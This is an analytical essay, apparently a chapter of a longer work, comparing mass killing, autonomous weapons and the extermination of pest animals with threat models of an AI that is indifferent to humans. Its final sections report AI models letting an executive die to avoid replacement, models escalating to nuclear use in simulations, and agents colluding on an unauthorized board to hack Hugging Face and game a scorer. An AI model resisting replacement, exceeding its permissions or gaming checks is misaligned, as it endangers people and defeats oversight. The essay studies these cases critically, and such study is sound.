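Computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction because they need no individual supervision. A small group could launch a million small armed drones, whereas a million rifles need a million people to fire them. Unlike nuclear weapons, the drones could kill selected people and leave buildings standing. In 2015, Russell and thousands of other researchers signed an open letter warning that such weapons would be ideal for "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

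Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, thinks Russell's scenario underestimates defenses. Small drones have short ranges, and nets, walls and jamming can stop many of them. These defenses would protect a country with an army better than an unarmed minority attacked by its own government, such as the villagers of Guatemala's highlands, who could not have organized an air defense.

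Recognizing the victims may be harder for a machine than killing them. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and often intermarried, and the killers relied on identity cards and local knowledge to identify Tutsi. A drone would need similar information from phones, population registers or photographs. A modern state may already have much of it, but misidentifying people could endanger its own supporters.

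Armies have begun to automate the choice of targets. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said the system was a database analysts used to cross-check intelligence. Human crews still carried out the strikes.

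### Machines without rage

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot feels no anger or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire because it does not need to protect itself. Arkin has proposed software that would block unlawful attacks and report abuses by human soldiers. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which fewer than half of the soldiers and Marines agreed that all noncombatants deserved dignity and respect.

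This is a serious argument about atrocities such as My Lai, where frightened and vengeful American soldiers massacred Vietnamese villagers in 1968. Browning calls such violence "battlefield frenzy" and distinguishes it from "atrocity by policy", which governments plan and carry out methodically. Most of the men at Józefów had never been in combat, and rage was not why they were there. Replacing them with machines would have removed their pity and disgust but left the policy in place.

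Arkin's software could help only if it also blocked orders from the government that owned the weapons. A government planning a massacre would have a strong reason to remove it. Foreign suppliers might be able to lock such limits into the weapons they sell, but a country that builds its own could leave them out.

### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks in 2026

Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Ships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and crashes into them. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

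In Ukraine, both sides use software that keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. A person has usually chosen the target by then. But having a human pilot does not guarantee restraint. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region, which had killed nearly 150 people, were crimes against humanity. The pilots could see their victims on a screen. Each pilot can usually fly only one such drone at a time, so autonomy could greatly increase the number of attacks.

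Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but as of early October 2026 they had not agreed on a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for one by the end of 2026. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution urging progress toward negotiations, while the United States, Russia and Israel voted against it. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Its members are due to consider the results of the talks in November 2026.

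Even a strong agreement under the convention might not cover a government that used the same machines to kill an unarmed minority in peacetime, because the convention applies to armed conflict. Those killings would still break human rights law.

### The people a leader would still need

Automation would not let a leader kill alone as long as people built, supplied and commanded the machines.

| Task | Who did it in earlier mass killings | What machines could take over |
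|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victims | Leaders and their advisers | Nothing, as long as people make the decision |
| Identifying individuals | Clerks, local officials and neighbors | Much of the work, if records are good |
| Finding or gathering them | Police, soldiers and militias | Much of the searching, but less of the work of moving people |
| Killing them | Shooters, bomber crews and camp staff | Potentially all of it |
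| Building and supplying the weapons | Factory workers, engineers and drivers | Some of the work |

Any of these people could refuse, but some would find it harder than the shooters did to know what they were taking part in. An engineer may build a drone for national defense years before a new government uses it against civilians. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but other companies continued the work.

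Commanders and technicians would know more, and a leader would depend heavily on their loyalty. A few of them might be able to disable the weapons or use them against him. But he would have to persuade or frighten far fewer people than the 200,000 or so who took part in the Rwandan genocide, and he could choose them for their obedience.

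## The extermination of animals that people regard as threats

People have often tried to wipe out animals that kill their livestock, eat their crops or spread disease. They cannot coerce these animals or make peace with them, and for most of history few people gave much weight to the animals' lives, so the cost of killing (c_k) in the earlier inequality is almost entirely money and labor. Pest control therefore shows how people respond to a threat when moral restraint is weak.

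### Wolves in the United States

Colonists in Massachusetts offered a bounty for wolves in 1630, and almost every American state or territory later did the same. Montana started in 1883, paying $1 for a full wolfskin, according to Montana History Revealed's *EXTRA! Montana Newspapers Stories 1864-1922* (2017). Whitefish Pilot's *A history of American wolves, Part II* reports that hunters there had collected bounties on 80,730 wolves by 1918. Professional "wolfers" laced carcasses with strychnine. The Spokesman-Review's *Disease, poison controlled wolves* reports that Montana also directed its state veterinarian to infect captured wolves with mange and release them to spread it.

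The federal government joined the killing of predators in 1915, after ranchers lobbied for it. The U.S. Department of Agriculture's press release *Freeing the Range Country of Predatory Wild Animals* described an "army" of about 350 hunters and put earlier livestock losses to all predators at $20 million to $30 million a year. The department also ran a laboratory in Denver that experimented with strychnine, arsenic and cyanide. The department's 1920 report on New Mexico, which the National Wildlife Federation quotes, called for organized effort "until the last animal is taken".

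The official argument for killing wolves was economic. According to a government poster reproduced in PBS's *Wolf Wars*, the Custer Wolf had killed $25,000 worth of cattle in seven years, and a $500 bounty had failed to stop him. At that rate, killing him would have saved more than the bounty in less than two months. But the estimate came from stockmen, who wanted the government to pay for the hunting.

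Some Americans were cruel to wolves they had already caught, which money does not explain. In 1814 the naturalist John James Audubon watched an Ohio farmer climb into a pit where three trapped wolves cowered. The farmer cut their hamstrings, set his dogs on them and then shot them, saying he was "paying them off in full" for his lost livestock. The historian Jon Coleman opens *Vicious* (2004), his history of Americans and wolves, with this scene, according to *How the Wolf Became Bad* (Lehman, 2006). Other Americans dragged wolves behind horses or hid fishhooks in bait to pierce the wolves' guts.

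Coleman traces the cruelty toward wolves partly to folklore, in which they were thieves and man-eaters, and partly to settlers' fear of losing control. He told Guterman in *Americans' Brutal Near-Extermination of the Wolf* that killing a wolf was "a way to restore some kind of order". But he also found that most people who collected bounties were farmers who hunted in spring, when wolves were easiest to kill, even though they were busiest with planting then. Whatever they felt about wolves, these farmers chose an efficient time to kill them.

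The federal hunters who completed the extermination, by contrast, told stories that portrayed the "last wolf" of each district as a noble outlaw and mourned its death. Individual hunters evidently did not need to hate wolves to kill them. But Coleman argues that Americans had built their hatred of wolves into institutions that outlasted the danger, so hatred may still have mattered to the policy. Leader Maynard makes a similar argument about ideologies and the organizations that carry out mass killing. The extermination of wolves is therefore a poor example of killing from calculation alone.

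By 1967, when wolves first received federal protection, fewer than 1,000 remained in the lower 48 states, nearly all of them in Minnesota and on Isle Royale in Michigan. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 strengthened that protection, and in 1995 and 1996 the government released wolves in Yellowstone and central Idaho. Fewer than 8,000 now live on less than 15% of their historical range, according to a conservation group's lawsuit described in Knappenberger's *Feds face lawsuit over reversal on wolf recovery plan*.

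Coleman links the change to the growth of cities, since fewer and fewer Americans had ever lost a calf to a wolf. That makes it hard to tell whether people began to value wolves more or just had less to fear from them, though probably both happened. *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that ranchers still want fewer wolves, although data show that wolves kill few cattle. In September 2026 President Trump gave the Interior Department until 3 December to decide whether wolves had recovered enough to lose some or all of their federal protection.

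### China's war on sparrows

In 1955 farmers complained to Mao Zedong that sparrows ate their grain, and he put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, with rats, flies and mosquitoes. He went ahead even though biologists objected that sparrows also eat insects, which can make up 70 to 80% of a fledgling's diet. One of the biologists, Zhu Xi, warned that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744 but had to import them again after an outbreak of pests.

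From the spring of 1958, millions of people in China smashed sparrows' nests and eggs, shot the birds with slingshots, and banged pots and pans to keep them from landing until they fell dead from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let people in to chase the sparrows sheltering there, they surrounded it and drummed for two days. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

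*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the killing of sparrows affected harvests. The researchers used an ecological model to score how well each county suited sparrows, then compared crop yields before and after the campaign. Before the campaign, the scores did not predict farm output. Afterwards, rice yields fell 5.3% more and wheat yields 8.7% more in counties one standard deviation better suited to sparrows. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in those counties. The researchers estimate that killing sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine of 1959 to 1961, and nearly two million of the famine's 16.5 to 45 million deaths.

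The state also raised its grain quotas in the counties best suited to sparrows, which suggests that officials expected better harvests there. They had an economic motive but mistakenly ignored the birds' benefits. In March 1960, after scientists sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat, he replaced the birds on the list with bedbugs. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues could not find formal confirmation.

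Hostile language also accompanied the campaign against sparrows. One Chinese poem called the sparrow a "damned creature" and a criminal "for thousands of years", and said its day of reckoning had come. But the hostility seems to have served the campaign rather than caused it, because the government dropped the policy once it understood the harm it was doing. By contrast, the Americans Coleman describes kept torturing wolves when few were left to threaten anyone.

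### The screwworm and the sterile fly

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow. In the 1950s American scientists began to breed the flies in factories, sterilize them with radiation and release them from aircraft. A female usually mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male, none of her eggs hatch.

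The entomologist Edward Knipling, who devised the method, showed why it could eliminate a population completely. Suppose that a wild population of N females, with as many males, would multiply fivefold each generation, and that the government releases S sterile males each time. If females mate at random, the share who find a fertile male is N / (N + S), and the next generation has

5 × N × N / (N + S)

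females. With a million wild females at the start and nine million sterile males released every generation, the numbers fall like this:

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Share of matings that are fertile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5% |
| 3 | about 132,000 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 4 | about 9,500 | 950 | 0.1% |
| 5 | about 50 | 180,000 | 0.0006% |

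Sterile flies become more effective as the population shrinks, and the sixth generation would have no flies. The final step of the extermination, which a calculating leader would often skip, is therefore the cheapest. Hunting usually works the other way, because the last wolves are the hardest to find and cost the most to kill.

The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966. The campaign then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America to Panama, where governments kept releasing sterile flies as a barrier. In 2023 cases surged in Panama, and the fly spread north again. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization partly blames the illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance. The first case of the current American outbreak was a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, on 3 June 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as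 Texas outbreak expands* (2026). KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports that by 29 November officials had confirmed 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them that month.

Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins called stopping the fly "a national security priority" in 2025, according to NZ Herald's *First US human screwworm case in years*. The program shows almost no sign of hatred or cruelty, though many people no doubt find the maggots disgusting. Its workers raise enormous numbers of the insect they want to eliminate. They kill few flies directly because the method works by preventing births. The Genocide Convention lists preventing births as an act of genocide when the aim is to destroy a human group.

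### Gene drives against malaria mosquitoes

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them in Africa. Target Malaria, a research consortium based at Imperial College London and the University of Oxford, hopes to use a gene drive to suppress the mosquitoes that carry the disease. A mosquito normally passes a genetic change to about half of its offspring, but a gene drive raises that to nearly all, so a rare change can roughly double in frequency each generation.

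One version disrupts the *doublesex* gene, so that females who inherit the change from both parents cannot lay eggs. As the change spreads, fewer females reproduce and the population collapses. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that caged populations have died out in the laboratory. Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild by November 2026. UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions* reports that Target Malaria hopes to start field trials by 2030, but that Burkina Faso suspended the group's work there in August 2025 and later ended the project, citing biosafety risks and scientific sovereignty.

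The researchers' choice of targets is good evidence of their motive. They are studying four of the world's more than 3,500 mosquito species. They are also working on mosquitoes that would stay alive but could not transmit malaria. Someone who wanted revenge on mosquitoes would have little interest in that approach, but someone who only wants to end malaria would find it as good as killing mosquitoes if it worked equally well.

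### Insects as soldiers and enemies as insects

The historian Edmund Russell studied how pest control and war influenced each other in his 1996 article "Speaking of Annihilation" and in *War and Nature* (2001), which argues that the two developed together, sharing ideas, institutions and technology. During the First World War, an American entomologist described crop pests as "fifty billion German allies". L. O. Howard, the head of the federal Bureau of Entomology, called for "warfare against insect life" and more money for his bureau, according to In These Times' *Beating Swords into Plowshares, Poison Gas into Pesticides*.

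In the Second World War the comparison was reversed, and people were likened to lice. In March 1945, the month of the Tokyo firebombing, the Marine Corps magazine *Leatherneck* printed a cartoon of a louse with caricatured Japanese features and said that its breeding grounds around Tokyo must be annihilated. In April 1943 Himmler told SS officers that antisemitism was exactly the same as delousing, a matter of cleanliness and not of ideology.

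Chemicals also passed in both directions between pest control and the killing of people. After the First World War, the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service tested its gases on insects. In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. At Auschwitz the SS killed most of its victims with Zyklon B, a cyanide product sold for fumigating buildings and clothes.

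The shared chemistry is weak evidence about anyone's attitudes, because a poison that stops an insect's breathing or nerves may well do the same to a person. The borrowed language is stronger evidence. Americans were already at war with Germany, so calling insects German allies gave them an extra reason to fight the insects. Calling people lice suggests that killing them needs no more justification than killing lice does.

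### Harmless species and pests with defenders

People usually do not exterminate animals they do not value, because it is expensive and often fails. The federal predator program killed far more coyotes than wolves (20,241 and 849 in its 1918 report, quoted in High Country News' *Looking back on a century of poisoning predators*), yet coyotes later spread across most of the continent. Rats, flies and mosquitoes survived Mao's campaign. The screwworm still lives in South America, and its return to areas that had eliminated it shows that regional eradication lasts only as long as governments keep paying for it.

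Exterminating a species has been easier on islands. Between 1888 and 1909, Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 thylacines, marsupial predators that farmers accused of killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936.

People usually leave harmless animals alone or destroy them by accident. Bachman's warbler, a small songbird that threatened nobody, died out after Americans cleared the southern swamp forests where it nested. Even the wolf's decline was partly accidental, since settlers also took its land and shot the deer and bison it ate. Placing little value on an animal's life therefore doesn't lead people to campaign against it unless it also causes trouble.

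Some threatening animals now have defenders. Common Dreams' *Outrage Over 'Depraved' Idaho Program Paying Hunters Thousands of Dollars* reports outrage at a program that paid hunters $24,000 in 2026 for killing a dozen newborn wolf pups. In 2025 a group of ethicists and scientists led by Gregory Kaebnick considered in *Science* whether it would be right to use genetic methods to drive the screwworm extinct, and concluded that deliberate extinction could be acceptable only very rarely. Opponents of mosquito gene drives in Burkina Faso worry mainly about the effects on ecosystems, so they are not necessarily defending the mosquito for its own sake.

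### Removing a restraint

The animals that people wanted to punish were the ones they described in human terms. The Ohio farmer talked as if his wolves owed him a debt, and the Chinese poet called sparrows criminals. Similarly, people in the earlier experiments who imagined punishing a stranger saw more of a mind in him. Some of the difference between how people treated wolves and flies has a simpler explanation, which is that a wolf can visibly suffer and a fly is hard to torture. Still, people are not necessarily cruelest to the creatures they consider least like themselves.

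Screwworm control is the clearest evidence that people can set out to eradicate a whole population solely because it is costly and threatening. Ranchers had no reluctance to kill the fly, so nobody had to teach them to despise it first. The psychologist Herbert Kelman thought that dehumanization removes a restraint on killing, one that never protected the screwworm and has protected wolves only recently. If he was right, dehumanization makes killing easier without supplying a reason to kill, and people would be more likely to neglect than exterminate a group they saw as less than human but harmless.

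The comparison with animals can't establish this, because people don't see flies as human in the first place. As Over argued, calling people lice also accuses them of being dangerous. If the restraint theory is right, killers get their motive from that accusation, and they are less reluctant to act on it because they see their victims as less than human.

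## Whether an AI indifferent to people fits either explanation

An AI whose goals gave human lives no weight would relate to people roughly as ranchers relate to the screwworm. It would not be reluctant to kill them, but it would have a reason to only if they were a danger or had something it could use. Some AI researchers argue that a powerful enough AI of this kind would kill everyone, partly to protect itself. If they are right, a security motive could lead to extermination without hatred or an exclusionary ideology.

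### Why AIs with different goals might use the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, stop people from changing its goals and acquire resources, unless its designers prevented this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for a broader version of the idea, that agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means. An AI that proves theorems and one that makes paperclips would both fail if someone switched them off, and both could do more with more electricity.

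Instrumental convergence does not by itself imply that an AI would kill anyone. Removing obstacles is useful to almost any agent, but circumstances determine whether people are obstacles and whether killing them is the best way to remove them.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares 2023) gives two reasons why a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill them even if it were indifferent to them. The first is that it could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to capture its power, the Earth would freeze. The second is that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone did not. Soares thinks killing everyone would probably be easier than making everything the AI builds robust against such a rival. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky also argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds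 It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence might kill people without hating them, because they could interfere with it or build a rival.

An AI would have a security motive for killing people only if it did so to prevent interference or stop a rival. An AI that froze the Earth to power its computers would kill people by destroying their habitat, much as Americans killed off Bachman's warbler.

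Soares uses the example of horses to answer the argument that an AI might leave people alone, just as people have not exterminated cows. He says that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining horses are around because some people like them. An indifferent AI would not like people, so they would be safe only as long as they were useful to it or not worth the trouble of killing.

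### How such an AI would differ from a human leader

Human leaders who order a mass killing may have to overcome their own reluctance and that of the people they send to do it. An indifferent AI would have no reluctance of its own, and if it controlled enough machines, it would not need human killers. Unlike autonomous weapons under human command, these machines would not need a person to choose the victims. The AI would therefore not need dehumanization to overcome anyone's reluctance to kill.

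An indifferent AI would also not need three of Leader Maynard's six hardline ideas: that its victims are guilty, that they are outsiders and that killing them shows toughness. The other three are that civilians are dangerous, that killing will bring great benefits and that nothing else will work. These are partly predictions, and an AI could make them without any moral view of the victims.

But without an ideology that exaggerates the threat, the AI might predict that sparing people is the better choice. The Nazis killed Jewish infants because they believed in a danger that did not exist. An AI that judged the danger accurately would see that infants cannot build a superintelligence, and that adults would need large numbers of advanced computer chips, which come from a small number of factories. It could remove most of the danger by destroying those factories.

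A long planning horizon weakens this argument. If the chance of people building a dangerous rival were only 0.1% a year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be about 63%. Himmler's fear that Jewish children would grow up to take revenge was selective, but an AI that planned for centuries would have to consider what everyone's descendants might do. But the AI would probably also become more powerful over that time, and the yearly risk might fall to almost nothing.

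An indifferent AI is therefore closer than any human leader to the calculating leader in the strategic account. The ideological account explains how people come to see others as legitimate targets, so it applies little to an agent that never saw anyone as off limits. But the strategic account does not imply that the AI would choose extermination, because that depends on how well the alternatives work.

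### Disarming people or killing them

The earlier inequality, which weighs the extra protection from killing against its extra cost, also applies to an AI. Here q is the chance that people will seriously threaten the AI's goals if it does nothing, and L is what it would lose. Suppose the best alternative to killing people is to disarm them by destroying chip factories and monitoring what they build. Suppose also that L is 100, that killing everyone removes all of the risk, and that disarming them removes 99% of it. The extra protection from killing is then worth at most 1 unit. The table shows how the choice depends on the costs, again with invented numbers.

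| Risk removed by disarming | Extra cost of killing | Killing looks better if |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | q is above 0 |
| 99% | 0.5 | q is above 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | Never, because q would have to exceed 5 |
| 99% | −0.5, because disarming costs more | Always, even if q is 0 |

The first row is the threat argument in its purest form. If killing people has no greater drawbacks for the AI than disarming them, even a tiny danger is a reason to kill everyone. This is where an indifferent AI differs most from the calculating human leader in the earlier example, who would not kill women, children and old people because doing so would hurt him more than it protected him. If the AI would lose almost nothing by killing the last people, it would do so for a tiny gain in safety.

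But even a small extra disadvantage to killing people changes the result, and an indifferent AI could face practical ones. If it still relied on people to run power stations and make chips, it would lose a great deal by killing them. People would also fight harder against extermination than against the loss of their chip factories. The threat argument is therefore strongest for an AI that no longer needs people and could kill them before they resisted.

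In the last row, the AI kills people because guarding them, or leaving them the land and energy they need, would use more resources than killing them. Its motive is then resources rather than security, since it would do the same even if people were certain never to threaten it. Soares is right that both motives give an indifferent AI reason to kill people, but killing them to save resources would not show that a security motive alone leads to extermination.

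### The dispute over slight kindness

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees with Soares about whether an AI would be completely indifferent. In an online reply to Soares, he put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing people would give an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept losses this small to keep them alive.

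Christiano thinks some kindness is plausible because an AI's preferences may be a messy mixture, and only a tiny share of them would have to be kind. He also sees almost no selection pressure against so little kindness. Soares answers that his essay was about a truly indifferent AI, and that showing AI is unlikely to care about people at all requires a further argument. He believes that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as giving it the goals people want.

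In the inequality, kindness is the weight the AI gives to sparing people. The two men mainly disagree about whether that weight would be zero or just very small. If it were zero, the first row of the table would apply, and the slightest danger from people could be enough reason to kill them.

How much kindness would be enough depends on why the AI would otherwise kill. Let the 100 units in the example stand for everything the AI hopes to achieve. At Christiano's higher estimate, the resources that people use would cost it a billionth of that, or 0.0000001 units, so a minute amount of kindness would save them. Sparing people could be far more expensive for an AI worried about its security. If q is 1% and disarming removes 99% of the risk, the remaining danger costs it

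100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 units

That is 100,000 times as much as the resources. So slight kindness answers the resource argument much better than the threat argument, unless the AI can make people almost perfectly harmless. A superintelligence might well manage that, since it could watch people more closely than any human government can.

Slight kindness would also not guarantee a good outcome. Christiano accepts that an AI might care about people in a way that conflicts with what they want for themselves. It might also satisfy a slight concern for humanity by keeping only a few thousand people alive, which would still be mass killing, though not extermination.

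### Giving an AI a reason to keep the peace

An AI indifferent to people could still have something to lose by killing them if it expected to gain from trading with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights.

Salib and Goldstein start from the premise that people threaten an AI as much as it threatens them. Under current law, companies own the AI systems they make. A company will want to shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 40% if it can replace that AI with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein argue that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other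 does, although both would be better off at peace.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 units from peace and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves it with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (5 rather than 3) or hostile (1 rather than 0). If trade adds 4 units to each side's gain from peace, peace is worth 7, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. This illustrates the argument that trade can make peace stable. A weakness of the argument is that attacking is still better if the other side is about to attack, so each side has to expect the other to keep the peace.

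Salib and Goldstein reject simpler solutions. Threatening to punish an AI would not deter it much if it already expected people to shut it down. People could promise not to shut it down, but it would have little reason to expect them to keep the promise as AI improved. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Ordinary contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer, are small enough for courts to enforce, and many of them would make continuing the relationship valuable to both sides.

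In the earlier example, killing people instead of disarming them gives the AI extra protection worth at most 1 unit. If the other costs were equal, an AI that cared nothing about their lives would still spare them if trade with them were worth more than that.

The proposal works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could last longer than many expect, because people may keep a comparative advantage. Even an AI that was better at everything could gain by concentrating on its most valuable work and paying people to do the rest. Soares expects a sufficiently capable AI to take people apart once it can turn their atoms into better trading partners. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking their resources. It also did not keep horses in work once machines could do the same jobs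 more cheaply. Trade could make an early, moderately powerful AI safer, but it would probably give little protection against the superintelligence that worries Soares.

### AI trained on human writing

The AI discussed so far is imaginary and has no human attitudes. Companies train today's language models on large amounts of human writing, including moral philosophy, the laws of war, propaganda and strategy manuals. These models may absorb human reluctance to kill, human reasons for killing, or both. An AI built from them might then need something like an ideology to overcome its reluctance, and might have learned one from that writing.

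Experiments and one serious incident show AI systems choosing harmful actions to reach a goal. None of them shows a motive to exterminate anyone.

"Agentic Misalignment", a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, tested 16 models from several companies in invented office settings. The most extreme test let a model cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a company executive's life. According to Fortune (2025), most of the models were willing to take actions that led to his death when he planned to replace them and his agenda conflicted with their assigned goal. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived" and did not think anyone would deploy current models in this way.

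The executive was an obstacle, so the result fits a strategic explanation of why a model might remove him. But the researchers made him a certain threat, which put q in the inequality close to 1, and gave the model an easy way to let him die, so killing him had little downside. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a model would judge an uncertain danger, and no evidence of whether it would kill people who were not in its way. Companies have also released several generations of models since the test.

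In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games simulating nuclear crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

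The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Payne says that GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation's random accidents made its choices more extreme, although some of his footnotes describe these strikes as its own choice. When GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons, it tried to limit them to military targets. Gemini, by contrast, made a coercive threat to attack the enemy's "population centers" unless the enemy stopped its operations.

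The same study suggests that restraint can easily depend on the situation. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the other differences. He thinks the model's training probably gave it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. This resembles the way Britain turned to bombing cities after other methods had failed.

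Payne's models were also playing characters. Their instructions described one leader as an ideologically fervent risk-taker facing "an imperialist power determined to maintain global hegemony", and the rules gave territory to the side that escalated further. The setup encouraged models to imitate Cold War leaders, which may be why they wrote about saving face and deterring rivals around the world. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 21 games. The study is better evidence that models can reproduce human threat narratives than that an indifferent AI would start a war.

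### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

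ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

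The agents attacked Hugging Face, which was not a threat to them, because they thought it had information they could use. This is closer to the resource argument than to the threat argument. Their behavior only partly fits instrumental convergence. They collected passwords and tried to remove an obstacle, but some of them deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An agent that put its own success or survival first would not have done that.

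Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in, although the agents recognized that it was unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a belief that the research would be useful and a general inclination to help their "peers". The inclination to help seems to fit the situationist explanation of mass killing, in which people go along with their comrades, better than either of the other two. But stealing data is very different from shooting villagers, and OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate with one another in some situations.

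The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the attackers' written reasoning. They had only six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Those agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the attackers. The investigation did not cover whether the attackers would have done something worse in other circumstances.

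The incident also gives a reason to doubt that an AI without an ideology would judge threats accurately. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, so they did not use this method. Without any hatred or propaganda, hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around a check that OpenAI had never added.

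## What the rarity of purely strategic extermination says about AI

Human history seems to be evidence against the idea that an indifferent AI would kill everyone. Powerful states have lived beside weaker peoples for thousands of years and have often feared them, but few tried to kill them all. Most of the crises in Harff's study did not lead to genocide or politicide. An exclusionary ideology raised the odds, though it should have added little if fear and power were enough. The instrumental convergence thesis therefore looks like a poor guide to what powerful agents do.

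Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a state seeking power does not necessarily destroy its competitors, perhaps because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to drive people extinct to get it.

### Melos, Carthage, the Mongols and Tasmania

A single clear case of extermination for strategic reasons alone would weaken the objection. The likeliest candidates come from ancient, medieval and colonial wars.

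In 416 BC Athens demanded that the small island of Melos join its empire. In Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys express no hatred. They say that leaving Melos independent would make Athens look weak to its other subjects. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. Thucydides probably composed the speeches himself, but the reasoning he reports is almost purely strategic. It is also coercive, because the Melians could have saved themselves by submitting at the start, and their fate was meant as a lesson to other islands. Eleven years earlier, the Athenians had voted to kill all the men of Mytilene, a rebellious ally. They reversed the decision the next day, after a speaker argued that future rebels would have no reason to surrender if Athens killed those who did.

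Rome had already beaten Carthage twice when it attacked again in 149 BC. The Carthaginians gave up hostages and weapons but refused to abandon their city and move inland. Roman soldiers took the city three years later, killed many of its people and sold about 50,000 survivors into slavery. Rome destroyed Carthage as a political body, which is enough for Harff's category, but it did not try to kill every Carthaginian. Ideology may also have played a part. The historian Ben Kiernan calls this the first genocide and compares the thinking of Cato, the senator who pressed hardest for war, with that of modern perpetrators.

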